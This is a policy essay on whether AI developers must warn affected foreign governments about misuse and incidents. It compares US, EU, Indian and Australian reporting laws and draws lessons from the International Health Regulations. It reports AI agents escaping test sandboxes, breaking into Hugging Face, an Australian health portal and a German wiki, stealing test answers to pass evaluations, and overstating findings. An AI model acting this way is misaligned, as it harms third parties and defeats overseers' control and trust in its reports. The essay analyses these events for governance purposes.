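# Telling other countries: AI developers' duties to share misuse and incident information with affected governments

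## What developers learn about misuse, and who hears of it now

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of their customers use the models over the internet, so conversations and the models' actions pass through computers the developer controls, and the developer can log them. Occasionally these logs contain evidence that someone in another country has been harmed by a crime, a computer break-in or a runaway AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools). Whether and how soon that country's government finds out still depends mostly on the company's decision.

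A developer's home state is the country where it has its headquarters and whose law governs it first. For Anthropic and OpenAI, that is the United States. An affected state is any country whose people, systems or territory an event harms or threatens, and a single event can affect a dozen states. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or helped cause harm or unauthorised access, through a user or through its own actions. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A notice is a message that tells a government about an event, and the threshold is the level of seriousness or certainty above which the developer must send one.

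Two cases in 2026 made developers' disclosure of misuse and incidents a political issue. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government heard about it almost three months later (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). In Canada, a shooting at Tumbler Ridge raised the question of when a developer should tell the police what it knows about a user.

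### What the logs contain

Misuse intelligence is what a developer learns from its own systems about people using its models to do harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including cyber operations, influence campaigns, surveillance of dissidents, fraud, biological misuse and weapons development. In one case, a group that Anthropic ties to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group broke into a government technology authority in North Africa and took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies. Anthropic does not name the country. It says that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", so a reader cannot tell whether that government received any.

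Sometimes the developer's own agent does the harm, with no malicious customer involved. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models, set to break into a mock network that should have had no connection to the internet, instead broke into the real systems of three organisations. They extracted credentials from one of them and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes a worse event, in which OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first treated this as a security failure and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

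In cases like these the developer has caused the incident as well as witnessed it, which gives it more reason to keep quiet. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not confirm that a swarm of its agents had attacked a German wiki until after Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to say nothing. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

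Developers also learn of weaknesses that a model finds in other people's systems, which may not have harmed anyone yet. Such a finding is as valuable to an attacker as to the maintainers who can repair the software, so telling more people is not always safer. A flaw in widely used software also exposes every country that runs it, so there is no short list of affected states. Software security has a routine for handling such flaws, coordinated by CERTs (computer emergency response teams), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the non-profit MITRE. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, describes this coordination as powerful but adds that reporters of AI flaws have yet to make full use of it.

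The categories overlap in practice. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face through a "zero-day", a previously unknown vulnerability, in the test environment meant to contain them. The log of that event therefore recorded both a break-in, which concerned Hugging Face, and a flaw, which concerned anyone running the same software.

### How a developer finds out

The cheapest form of detection is a classifier, a program that scores requests or actions for signs of harm. Some classifiers work in real time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one for the company's own tests. When a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

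A classifier's flag is only a suspicion, since a novelist and a stalker may ask for much the same thing. Human reviewers read the flagged material and decide whether it is misuse. For serious cases, some companies employ threat-intelligence investigators, who follow an operation across sessions and accounts and try to identify who is behind it. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity, and it credits automated safeguards and its Threat Intelligence team with finding them. The figure excludes any offenders the company missed.

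Incidents that these checks miss may be found later by searching old records. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs to find its three break-ins, and a later search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. OpenAI's search is larger. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* puts it at about 50 petabytes of logs, which the company is working through month by month on roughly 7,000 processors at a cost of more than half a million dollars a day. Three rounds of AI review narrow the results of a broad search, and human investigators then look at each remaining case.

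Searches of this kind find old events. The earliest of Anthropic's break-ins dated from April 2026. The company began looking on 23 July, had identified all three by the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July, so nearly all of the delay came before the search began. This pattern is common when a developer's own agents do the harm during testing, and Anthropic concedes that real-time monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner.

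### Why the affected state sees less

A hospital or ministry under attack sees traffic arriving at its own machines, perhaps from a rented server in a third country or through a login with a valid password. That traffic may not reveal that an AI model produced it. The instructions behind the attack, the list of other targets and the model's notes on what it took are in the developer's logs, across the border. The victim may not know to look for an attack at all. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, and when the company disclosed the break-ins it had reached two of them, neither of which had noticed.

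The problem is worse when an operation crosses several countries, because each country's police and security agencies see only their own victims. Two break-ins in one country look like ordinary crime, and only the developer can see that they belong to a campaign against thirty targets.

Governments sometimes detect an incident themselves. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 while evaluating OpenAI's models. The institute stopped the evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. But it controlled the machines involved, and a government whose hospitals are under attack from abroad would not.

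The developer also sees only part of an incident. It knows what its own model did, but usually loses sight of stolen data once the attacker moves it elsewhere or switches to a rival's model. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, expect knowledge of AI incidents to be spread among many parties, as it is in other industries. They cite the US register of aircraft collisions with wildlife, where air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% that others had already filed. An affected state that is told early can likewise supply information the developer lacks, such as whether anyone has used the stolen passwords.

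### Sharing and reporting

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which developers and officials often speak of as one thing. Information sharing is voluntary and continuous, goes in several directions, and depends on trust. Companies exchange warnings about threats before any specific incident has happened. Incident reporting starts when a specific event meets set criteria. The information goes one way, from the company to a designated authority, usually because a law or an agreement requires it.

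The Forum is made up of the companies themselves, which have an interest in what must be reported. It wants narrow, precise criteria for mandatory reports and would leave most near misses to voluntary channels. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, in keeping with the safety literature, but they too see a tension between learning from incidents and punishing companies for them. After looking at nine industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, they conclude that few reporting systems manage both, because a company that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. One remedy is reporting protection, a legal rule that limits how a regulator or an opponent in court may use a report against whoever made it.

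Voluntary arrangements mostly connect companies to one another. Members of the Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety-relevant information, and the pilot included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share with governments. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes lessons from AI failures as "learned in isolation and shared inconsistently, if at all". It proposes, among other options, a dedicated centre for exchanging such information. Such a centre could act as a clearing house, taking reports from many companies and passing each one to the authority concerned.

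Companies' own promises tend to leave them discretion over whether to share information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the safety framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, under which xAI "may notify" law enforcement of an imminent and significantly harmful event if it decides this is warranted. The paper gave xAI 25% for its commitments on sharing information with peers and governments, including some credit just for mentioning law enforcement.

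OpenAI has gone further in practice, at least for its own agents. By 26 September 2026 it had told more than 100 organisations about such activity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Zahn reports that OpenAI's rule is to notify an organisation when a model bypassed that organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services, and to lean towards notifying in doubtful cases. This is a definite and fairly low threshold, but OpenAI set it alone. The notices go to whoever runs the website, so a government hears directly only when the site is its own. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, adds voluntary public disclosure of its models' misbehaviour, which a foreign ministry may learn of if someone there reads it.

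### The espionage campaign of 2025

An espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 is a good test of the voluntary approach, because the company acted quickly and told people. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to target roughly thirty large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. A handful of the intrusions succeeded, including some against government agencies.

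Over the next ten days, Anthropic's investigators mapped the operation and banned accounts as they found them. The company says that in the same period it notified affected entities "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities; elsewhere it also mentions industry partners. It does not name the authorities or the countries where the targets were. Anthropic published its account on 13 November, about two months after it detected the operation.

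Anthropic may well have warned every government concerned, and it has a decent reason not to publish the list, which would identify the victims. But no outsider can check, and an official in one of the target countries could not have learned from the November account whether a ministry at home was on the list. The words "as appropriate" let the company choose whom to tell.

Claude frequently overstated its findings during the campaign and sometimes made things up, for instance claiming to hold credentials that turned out not to work. Someone therefore has to check the model's account of a break-in before a developer puts it in a notice, and that takes time the victims may not have.

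### Older systems for warning across borders

Public health has dealt with a similar problem for much longer. The International Health Regulations (IHR), a treaty, require states to notify the World Health Organization of dangerous outbreaks and to keep a contact point, a named office that receives notices and must act on them. The duty to notify falls on the government of the country where the outbreak occurs, whereas with AI a private company in one country may hold the evidence of harm in another.

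In computer security, CERTs, also known as CSIRTs, handle incidents for a country or an organisation. They issue warnings, help victims and pass information to their counterparts abroad, but they depend on the information that reaches them. On 31 July, Thailand's national team, ThaiCERT, issued a bulletin, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), which relayed what OpenAI had already made public.

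### An invented case: eleven hospitals

The following case is invented. Someone opens an account with a developer in the United States, giving an address in state X. The account holder uses the developer's model, which runs on servers in the United States, to break into the booking systems of 11 hospitals, 8 in state Y and 3 in state Z. The logs hold login credentials for 40,000 patients.

The United States is the home state, and Y and Z are affected states. X is harder to classify because the registration shows only where somebody claimed to be, and the attacker may never have been there.

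Y has a CERT with staff on duty who could call the eight hospitals the same day. Z has no CERT. Its police have computer specialists, but they also use personal data against critics of the government, and a list of patients and their passwords would help them do that. The three hospitals in Z need the warning as much as the eight in Y. The developer has closed the account and has so far told nobody outside the company.

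## The reporting duties that exist and those planned

The developer in the hospital case probably has no legal duty to warn states Y and Z. A handful of laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents, and several governments plan more. Under each law, companies report to an authority in the territory that passed it, usually after someone has been seriously harmed. None of these laws requires that authority to warn other countries.

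### The laws side by side

California, New York and Illinois each have a law for frontier developers. All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term in identical words, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Arnold and Llerena write for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation.

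The EU's AI Act sets one reporting duty for companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, and another for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring. Companies can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show they comply with the Act, and the code sets deadlines that the Act leaves out.

In Asia, most of the duties in force come from rules that governments wrote for other purposes. India has the clearest ones, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

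| Law | Who must report | To whom | Trigger | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
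| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | A state agency | A critical safety incident | Arnold and Llerena give no deadline |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident: death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | The Act: "without undue delay". The Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
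| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The authority of the member state where the incident occurred; for some providers, the AI Office | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases |
| India, cyber-incident rules | Service providers, companies and public bodies | CERT-In, the national CERT | A listed cyber incident; guidance now names AI-assisted exploitation | 6 hours |
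| India, intermediary rules of 2026 | Online intermediaries, such as platforms | The appropriate authority | Material involving an offence that another statute already makes reportable | No period stated |

The American definition covers four kinds of event. Three of them require harm that has already happened, with a high threshold for casualties and damage at the upper end. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer. Stolen passwords for 40,000 hospital patients would fall under none of these unless somebody was injured as a result. If Y were an EU member state and the developer had signed the Code, the break-ins would have a fair chance of counting as a serious cybersecurity breach, and the AI Office would hear within five days. (A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, makes hosting services alert the police to suspected crimes that threaten life.)

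California's statute also lets the Office of Emergency Services forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. The definition of a critical safety incident does not depend on where the victims were, so a developer would have to report a catastrophe in Jakarta to the office. The office could then tell the federal government, but the statute does not provide for anyone to notify Indonesia.

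The 24-hour rule might allow developers to report to foreign authorities. It lets the developer report to any police or public safety agency "with jurisdiction", and a lawyer could argue that the Indonesian police have jurisdiction over a threat to people in Jakarta. But the rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and few events qualify.

Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries, provided the two sides have an arrangement that protects it. Arnold and Llerena see this as a way for American officials to learn what the AI Office learns, and they think the United States would be foolish not to set up such an arrangement, given how little it would take. The provision permits sharing but does not require it, and a country without an arrangement has no claim to information the AI Office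 holds.

Article 73 comes closer than any other rule in the table to a duty to tell the affected state. A company in San Francisco whose high-risk system injures people in Portugal must tell the Portuguese authority, because the injuries happened there. The rule works because all 27 member states share one law and have each named an authority to receive reports. But the EU has been moving away from this arrangement. Under the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, a defined class of providers reports directly to the AI Office instead of through the member states.

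### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most countries have neither a frontier developer of their own nor a place in the EU. Schwab and colleagues reviewed what laws, guidance, strategies and bills required as of 30 July 2026 in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. They break a reporting duty into four parts: a body to receive the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. They consider a duty unenforceable in practice if it lacks even one of these.

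Of the 105 entries on serious incident reporting, 78 record that a jurisdiction has no such rule, and 27 record some kind of provision. Eight jurisdictions have no reporting duty: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have none of their own, but EU law binds companies there directly. Canada already has a public body that evaluates AI models and could receive reports if Canada required them.

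Reporting duties seldom fall on the company that built the model. Of the 27 provisions, nine apply to a model's provider, and only three of those, all in EU law, are binding and in force. Korea has a binding AI statute that covers general-purpose models, but it creates no channel for reporting incidents. The only Korean duty is in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, under which financial companies tell their supervisor about AI incidents. A draft rule for operators of the largest models, on which Korea was consulting in the summer, may fill part of the gap. Japan's two provisions apply only within government procurement. Nineteen of the 27 provisions set no consequence for failing to report. This is partly deliberate in India, whose planned national incident database would separate reporting from punishment to encourage candour.

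Several countries route AI incidents through channels they built for financial crime, data breaches or cyberattacks. Reusing these channels is quick, and the regulator already has powers over the firms concerned. But the channels keep their original reporting triggers. Schwab and colleagues note that an AI incident involving no personal data, service outage or suspicious payment may not have to be reported, however bad its effects.

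The most important finding for cross-border cases is that every duty in the sample requires one actor to report on what it controls. A provider reports on its own model, a company using AI reports on its own use of it, and a public body reports on itself. No person or institution in the sample has to combine reports from several companies.

In the hospital example, a data-protection law in state Y would probably require each hospital to report its own breach once it had noticed it. The eight hospitals might therefore send eight unconnected reports, or none. Outside the EU, no binding duty in the sample would require the developer to disclose that one account was behind all the breaches.

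The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, assessed 24 countries from public information for *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). It found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and it identified the exchange of risk information between countries as a particularly clear gap. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among ten things the country's rules lack.

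### The Hugging Face breach under American law

The break-in at Hugging Face is a hard test for the American laws because almost everyone agrees that governments should hear of such an event. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one unreleased, could attack computer systems. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the models to an isolated environment. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible.

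Arnold and Llerena conclude that this was arguably not a critical safety incident. Three kinds of incident require harm, and they don't apply because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. The deception clause applies only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls, does so outside a test meant to bring out that behaviour, and the episode demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

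The evidence of deception is mixed. The agents got past restrictions and handed in stolen answers as their own work. But they may simply have used every means available to solve the task, and in July the public facts did not show whether they had tried to hide anything. The condition about testing is easier to meet. OpenAI wanted to see hacking, but only against a set target in a closed environment, so the test was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. The catastrophic risk condition is the hardest. A model that hacks better is more dangerous, but so is nearly every improved model, and stealing test answers is far less serious than causing mass casualties.

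OpenAI's later finding of misalignment makes deception somewhat easier to argue but does little for the question of catastrophic risk, so the doubt remains.

Arnold and Llerena's objection applies beyond this one event. A company often cannot know whether a model was deceiving it, or whether the public faces more risk, until somebody has investigated, and the purpose of a report is to start that investigation. A law that requires companies to have these answers before they report will miss the cases where the answers would have been most useful. Arnold and Llerena also point out that a mandatory report would have contained little more than a date and a short summary, and would not have had to explain how OpenAI detected the breach or how quickly it alerted the organisations affected.

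Some advocates want the law to cover the theft of a model or a loss of control even if no harm results, and to apply to models that companies use only internally. Under their proposal, a company busy containing an incident could send a brief notice first and the details later.

Lower triggers would mean more reports, and an emergency office in Sacramento may lack the staff to judge them. Arnold and Llerena answer that the existing reports are so light that widening them would add little work for companies, but this is less persuasive about the office's workload. They concede elsewhere that a report left in a state agency with limited authority brings little benefit. Some state laws also restrict what officials may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal AI use.

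None of this would have helped a foreign government. Hugging Face has a large office in Paris, but French officials would have had no right to see a report filed in Sacramento.

### The German wiki under the European code

The EU Code has a lower reporting threshold than the American laws, but it still did not clearly cover an incident in which OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, observes that the Code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the incident fits neither category cleanly. Nobody was hurt, and machine-written posts on an abandoned website are hard to describe as a serious cybersecurity breach. But safety regulators want to be warned when a swarm of agents spends weeks doing something its developer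 did not intend.

The Code does recognise near misses, but Schwab and colleagues explain that they reach the AI Office indirectly. If a company has reasonable grounds to believe that a near miss materially undermines its own case that the model is acceptably safe, it updates its safety framework or its report on the model, and the AI Office learns of the event from the update. The company therefore decides whether its own safety case has been damaged. Schwab and colleagues cite earlier research that calls this "detection asymmetry", meaning that developers both see the problems and choose whether to escalate them.

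### What developers promise of their own accord

Companies could make up for weak laws by promising to warn governments, and they have made some promises. When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident, it said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such behaviour and that it was working with dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide, which it did not name. The framework it published later in September promises public disclosure but not notices to governments.

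Other companies' written policies focus on dangerous capabilities and contain little about incidents. In the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy that applied during 2025, Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard ones. In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with appropriate government authorities if a model reached a dangerous level of capability that the company had not adequately mitigated. Because both policies depend on how capable a model is, neither would apply if a customer used a less capable model to break into a foreign hospital. Anthropic's promise also covers only its home government, and Google DeepMind does not specify which authorities are appropriate. xAI's "may notify" clause does cover events, but it lets the company decide whether to notify.

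None of these policies commits a company to warning a country's government simply because people there have been harmed. The omission is probably unintentional, because most of the policies were written before the summer of 2026, at a time when the companies worried mainly about models that could help build weapons and the US government was the obvious one to contact.

### Australia's planned law

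Among affected states, Australia has gone furthest towards writing a reporting duty. After the Medicare breach, ministers asked the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to examine what had gone wrong. The resulting *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* describes OpenAI's cooperation after the first contact as constructive, but judges the timing and method of that contact inadequate. It urges the government to demand major improvements in how AI companies report.

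On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The third is that it should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. A rule in those terms would clearly have covered the Medicare breach and an episode like the wiki, even if nobody had been injured. Both of the recommendation's examples start with the developer's own system, but its wording is open-ended, so a law could also cover customers' misuse of a model, which is the kind of incident the hospitals suffered.

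The government announced six duties on the same day, and EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) stresses that these are separate from the review's proposals. A frontier developer would have to:

- keep security controls over how it builds and deploys models;
- manage serious risks from its models;
- allow independent evaluations;
- report incidents quickly;
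- publish its safety and security framework;
- follow updated standards as the technology changes.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke these rules, including by failing to notify the government "rapidly" of a cybersecurity incident. The government is also considering a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply to a company whose model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop.

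The government has not set penalty amounts or specified how many hours or days "rapidly" means. Schwab and colleagues would count the missing deadline as a broken link, since companies cannot breach a deadline that has not been set. White & Case's *Australian AI Update*, a law firm briefing from July, expected legislation early in 2027, but in November the government declined to give a date. In October, a parliamentary committee with members from both main parties proposed placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee's final report, published in November, makes more than 40 recommendations.

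OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support a mandatory reporting framework for incidents like the one in June. Such support is easier to offer before a bill exists, but it suggests that reporting will be one of the less contested parts of the law.

### The European Commission's inquiries

The EU already has a law, and its AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. The summer's events have become the law's first test. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by mid-October the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the Hugging Face breach and the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. It added that the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen,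 the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

In early December the European Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open before the end of the month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

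Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models were being tested when they broke out. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the disagreement. The opposing argument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into a real company is acting in the real world. But neither developer planned a real-world test. If the exemption applies, the Act's reporting duty would not cover the events that most alarmed European officials, and the Commission would have to rely on what companies choose to disclose.

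### Whether an affected state can bind a developer abroad

A country may pass a law about conduct abroad that causes harm at home. Enforcing it is harder, because courts in the United States generally refuse to enforce another country's fines. The country needs something that it can act against at home, such as the developer's local office, local revenue or permission to sell.

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Australia is taking the same approach. Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points*, another law firm's briefing, interpreted the prime minister's July speech as a signal that access to the Australian market would come with conditions. The six duties fall on companies seeking to operate in the country. PM&C's reviewers recommended encouraging frontier companies to set up research, training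 and safety work in Australia "in order to maximise leverage" over them. This also gives the companies leverage, since a government that has worked to attract a data centre may be slow to fine its owner.

Sceptics doubt that much of this will work. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy researcher Anton Leicht, who argues that the US government treats control over its AI industry as a strategic matter, and that European enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. On this view, countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. This is a reasonable argument against rules that would change how a company trains its models, but a weaker one against a reporting duty, which is a small burden on a developer and which OpenAI says it would accept.

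A stronger objection to relying on any one country's law is that companies can comply separately in each market. When the EU tightened its data-protection law, many firms rebuilt their systems once and used them everywhere. Schwab and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI rules will not spread this way, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere while giving European regulators full documentation and others the legal minimum. Incident reports are even easier to limit to one regulator. Sending Kenya's government a copy of a report already written for the EU would take almost no effort, but no law requires it.

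Market access also fails as leverage when an AI system can cause harm without a customer. An agent that escapes from a test can reach any computer on the internet, including hospital computers in a country where the developer has never sold anything. That country has no sales to block.

States without a reporting law tend to rely on those that have one. Switzerland has only one instrument in the mapping, which an expert who reviewed the Swiss entry attributed to reliance on the reach of the EU's AI Act. Swiss companies benefit if the Act makes developers more careful, but the reports go to the AI Office. The Swiss government could see them only if it had a confidentiality arrangement and the Commission chose to share them. For the other seven countries with no duty, a warning would most likely come from a developer that chose to give one, a victim who noticed something, or a newspaper.

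Some countries without a law of their own may soon have one. Schwab and colleagues count Kenya's and Nigeria's drafts among the most demanding in their sample for companies that provide models, though both bills were still in committee in July. In the meantime, a government could follow India and add AI-assisted attacks to the incidents that must be reported to its CERT within hours. That requires no new statute where a cyber-reporting rule already exists, but the reports would come only from those whose own systems had been attacked.

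## Deciding whether an event must be notified

A developer that finds signs of harm in its logs has to decide whether they are serious or certain enough to report. Under most AI laws now in force, this depends on whether serious harm has already happened. Governments faced the same question with disease outbreaks, and since 2007 the International Health Regulations have given them a written test. Researchers have measured how well officials use it. The closest equivalent for AI incidents is a framework that its designers tried on ten cases in 2026.

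### The test in the health regulations

Under Article 6 of the IHR, each state must assess events in its territory with a "decision instrument", a one-page flowchart in Annex 2 of the treaty. It must then notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of every event that may constitute a public health emergency of international concern. The word "may" makes the threshold much lower, so states have to notify the WHO before anyone knows how bad an outbreak will be.

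Four diseases skip the questions in the flowchart. A state must notify every case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. Any other event that might concern other countries, including one with no known cause, goes through four questions:

- Does the event have a serious effect on public health?
- Is it unusual, or did it come as a surprise?
- Is there a real danger that it will spread to other countries?
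- Are other countries likely to restrict travel or trade because of it?

Two yes answers make the event notifiable. For some diseases known to spread fast, such as cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, officials must always work through the questions, even if the outbreak looks routine. If fewer than two answers are yes, the state does not have to notify yet, but under the flowchart, *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, officials should reassess when more information becomes available.

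According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*, a state has 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify. The 2024 amendments, as published by the Council of the EU, count the 24 hours from the assessment. A state that takes weeks to notice an outbreak can therefore still notify on time, and so could a developer that was slow to notice an incident, if it had the same deadlines. Anthropic's notices about its three test break-ins would roughly have met the 72-hour total, counted from the day the company had identified all three, but the earliest break-in was months old by then.

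Notifying the WHO is a separate step from declaring an emergency, which only its Director-General can do, on the advice of an expert committee. The online summary from the CDC, the US public health agency, confuses the two by presenting the two-of-four test for notification as the test for a declaration. The difference matters to anyone copying the system because a state that notifies is only reporting that something might be serious, so it can do so on thin evidence and leave others to judge whether it is.

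### How consistently officials apply it

*Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, by Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, reports a survey of the contact points that states maintain under the IHR, run between November 2009 and January 2010. Of the 193 contact points invited, 142 replied. For each of ten invented events, the officials answered the four questions and said whether their country should notify. Seven public health experts did the same, and the researchers treated an answer as correct if at least five of the seven gave it.

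On a typical event, 78% of the contact points gave the same answer. They agreed well on the six events that most of them would have notified, but split almost evenly on the other four, where a median of 55% gave the more common answer. The experts judged that five events needed a notice and four did not. The typical contact point agreed with them on four of the five, but on only two of the four. The experts could not agree on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in animals, which 78% of the contact points would have notified.

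About 64% of the officials also broke the rule at least once, by giving a final answer that contradicted their own answers to the four questions. Usually they had answered yes to two questions and then decided against a notice. Breaking the rule may have helped. Had they followed it strictly, the typical contact point would have cleared only one of the four harmless events, and would not have caught significantly more of the serious ones.

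Officials largely agreed when common sense was enough to decide, as with drinking water heavily contaminated with arsenic. They agreed less when the decision depended on an undefined threshold. For example, they disagreed over whether a moderate rise in dengue cases was serious, and Haustein and colleagues point out that only a defined case count would settle the question. They also warn that officials answering a survey may find it more acceptable to over-report than to miss something. In a real outbreak, ministers and trade interests would also try to influence the decision.

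Ten invented events are too few to measure error rates, so *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) used 175 real ones. An investigator applied Annex 2 to each event using only what people knew at the time, and three experts then judged with hindsight whether it had been of international concern. Annex 2 flagged 44 of the 46 events that the experts judged to be of international concern, a sensitivity of 95.6%. It also flagged 80 of the other 129, so only slightly more than a third of the notifications would have been for events of international concern.

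The investigator's answers matched the experts' verdicts least often on the questions about seriousness and unusualness. On seriousness they matched only half the time, compared with 81% for international spread and 96% for travel and trade restrictions. Edelstein and colleagues still consider the instrument adequate, because missing an epidemic does far more harm than sending an unnecessary notice, and states send few notices. The United States had 24 events on the WHO's secure website by December 2011, more than four years after the rules took effect, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*. Half of them concerned influenza, and one was an oil spill.

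In principle, the 24-hour limit for notifying causes less trouble than the questions in Annex 2. Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012) surveyed 133 contact points for *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, and 89% of those who answered called the limit reasonable. But 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify. To make Annex 2 easier to use, about half wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases, and two thirds wanted more worked cases to train on.

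### Eight steps for an AI incident

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, borrowed from the IHR, from financial regulation and from other fields to build a similar test for AI. An assessor takes an incident through eight criteria in order:

1. **Causation.** Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor?
2. **Scope.** Does an exclusion apply, for instance for military use? The framework adds none of its own and follows existing law.
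3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or did the developer lose control of a model?
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
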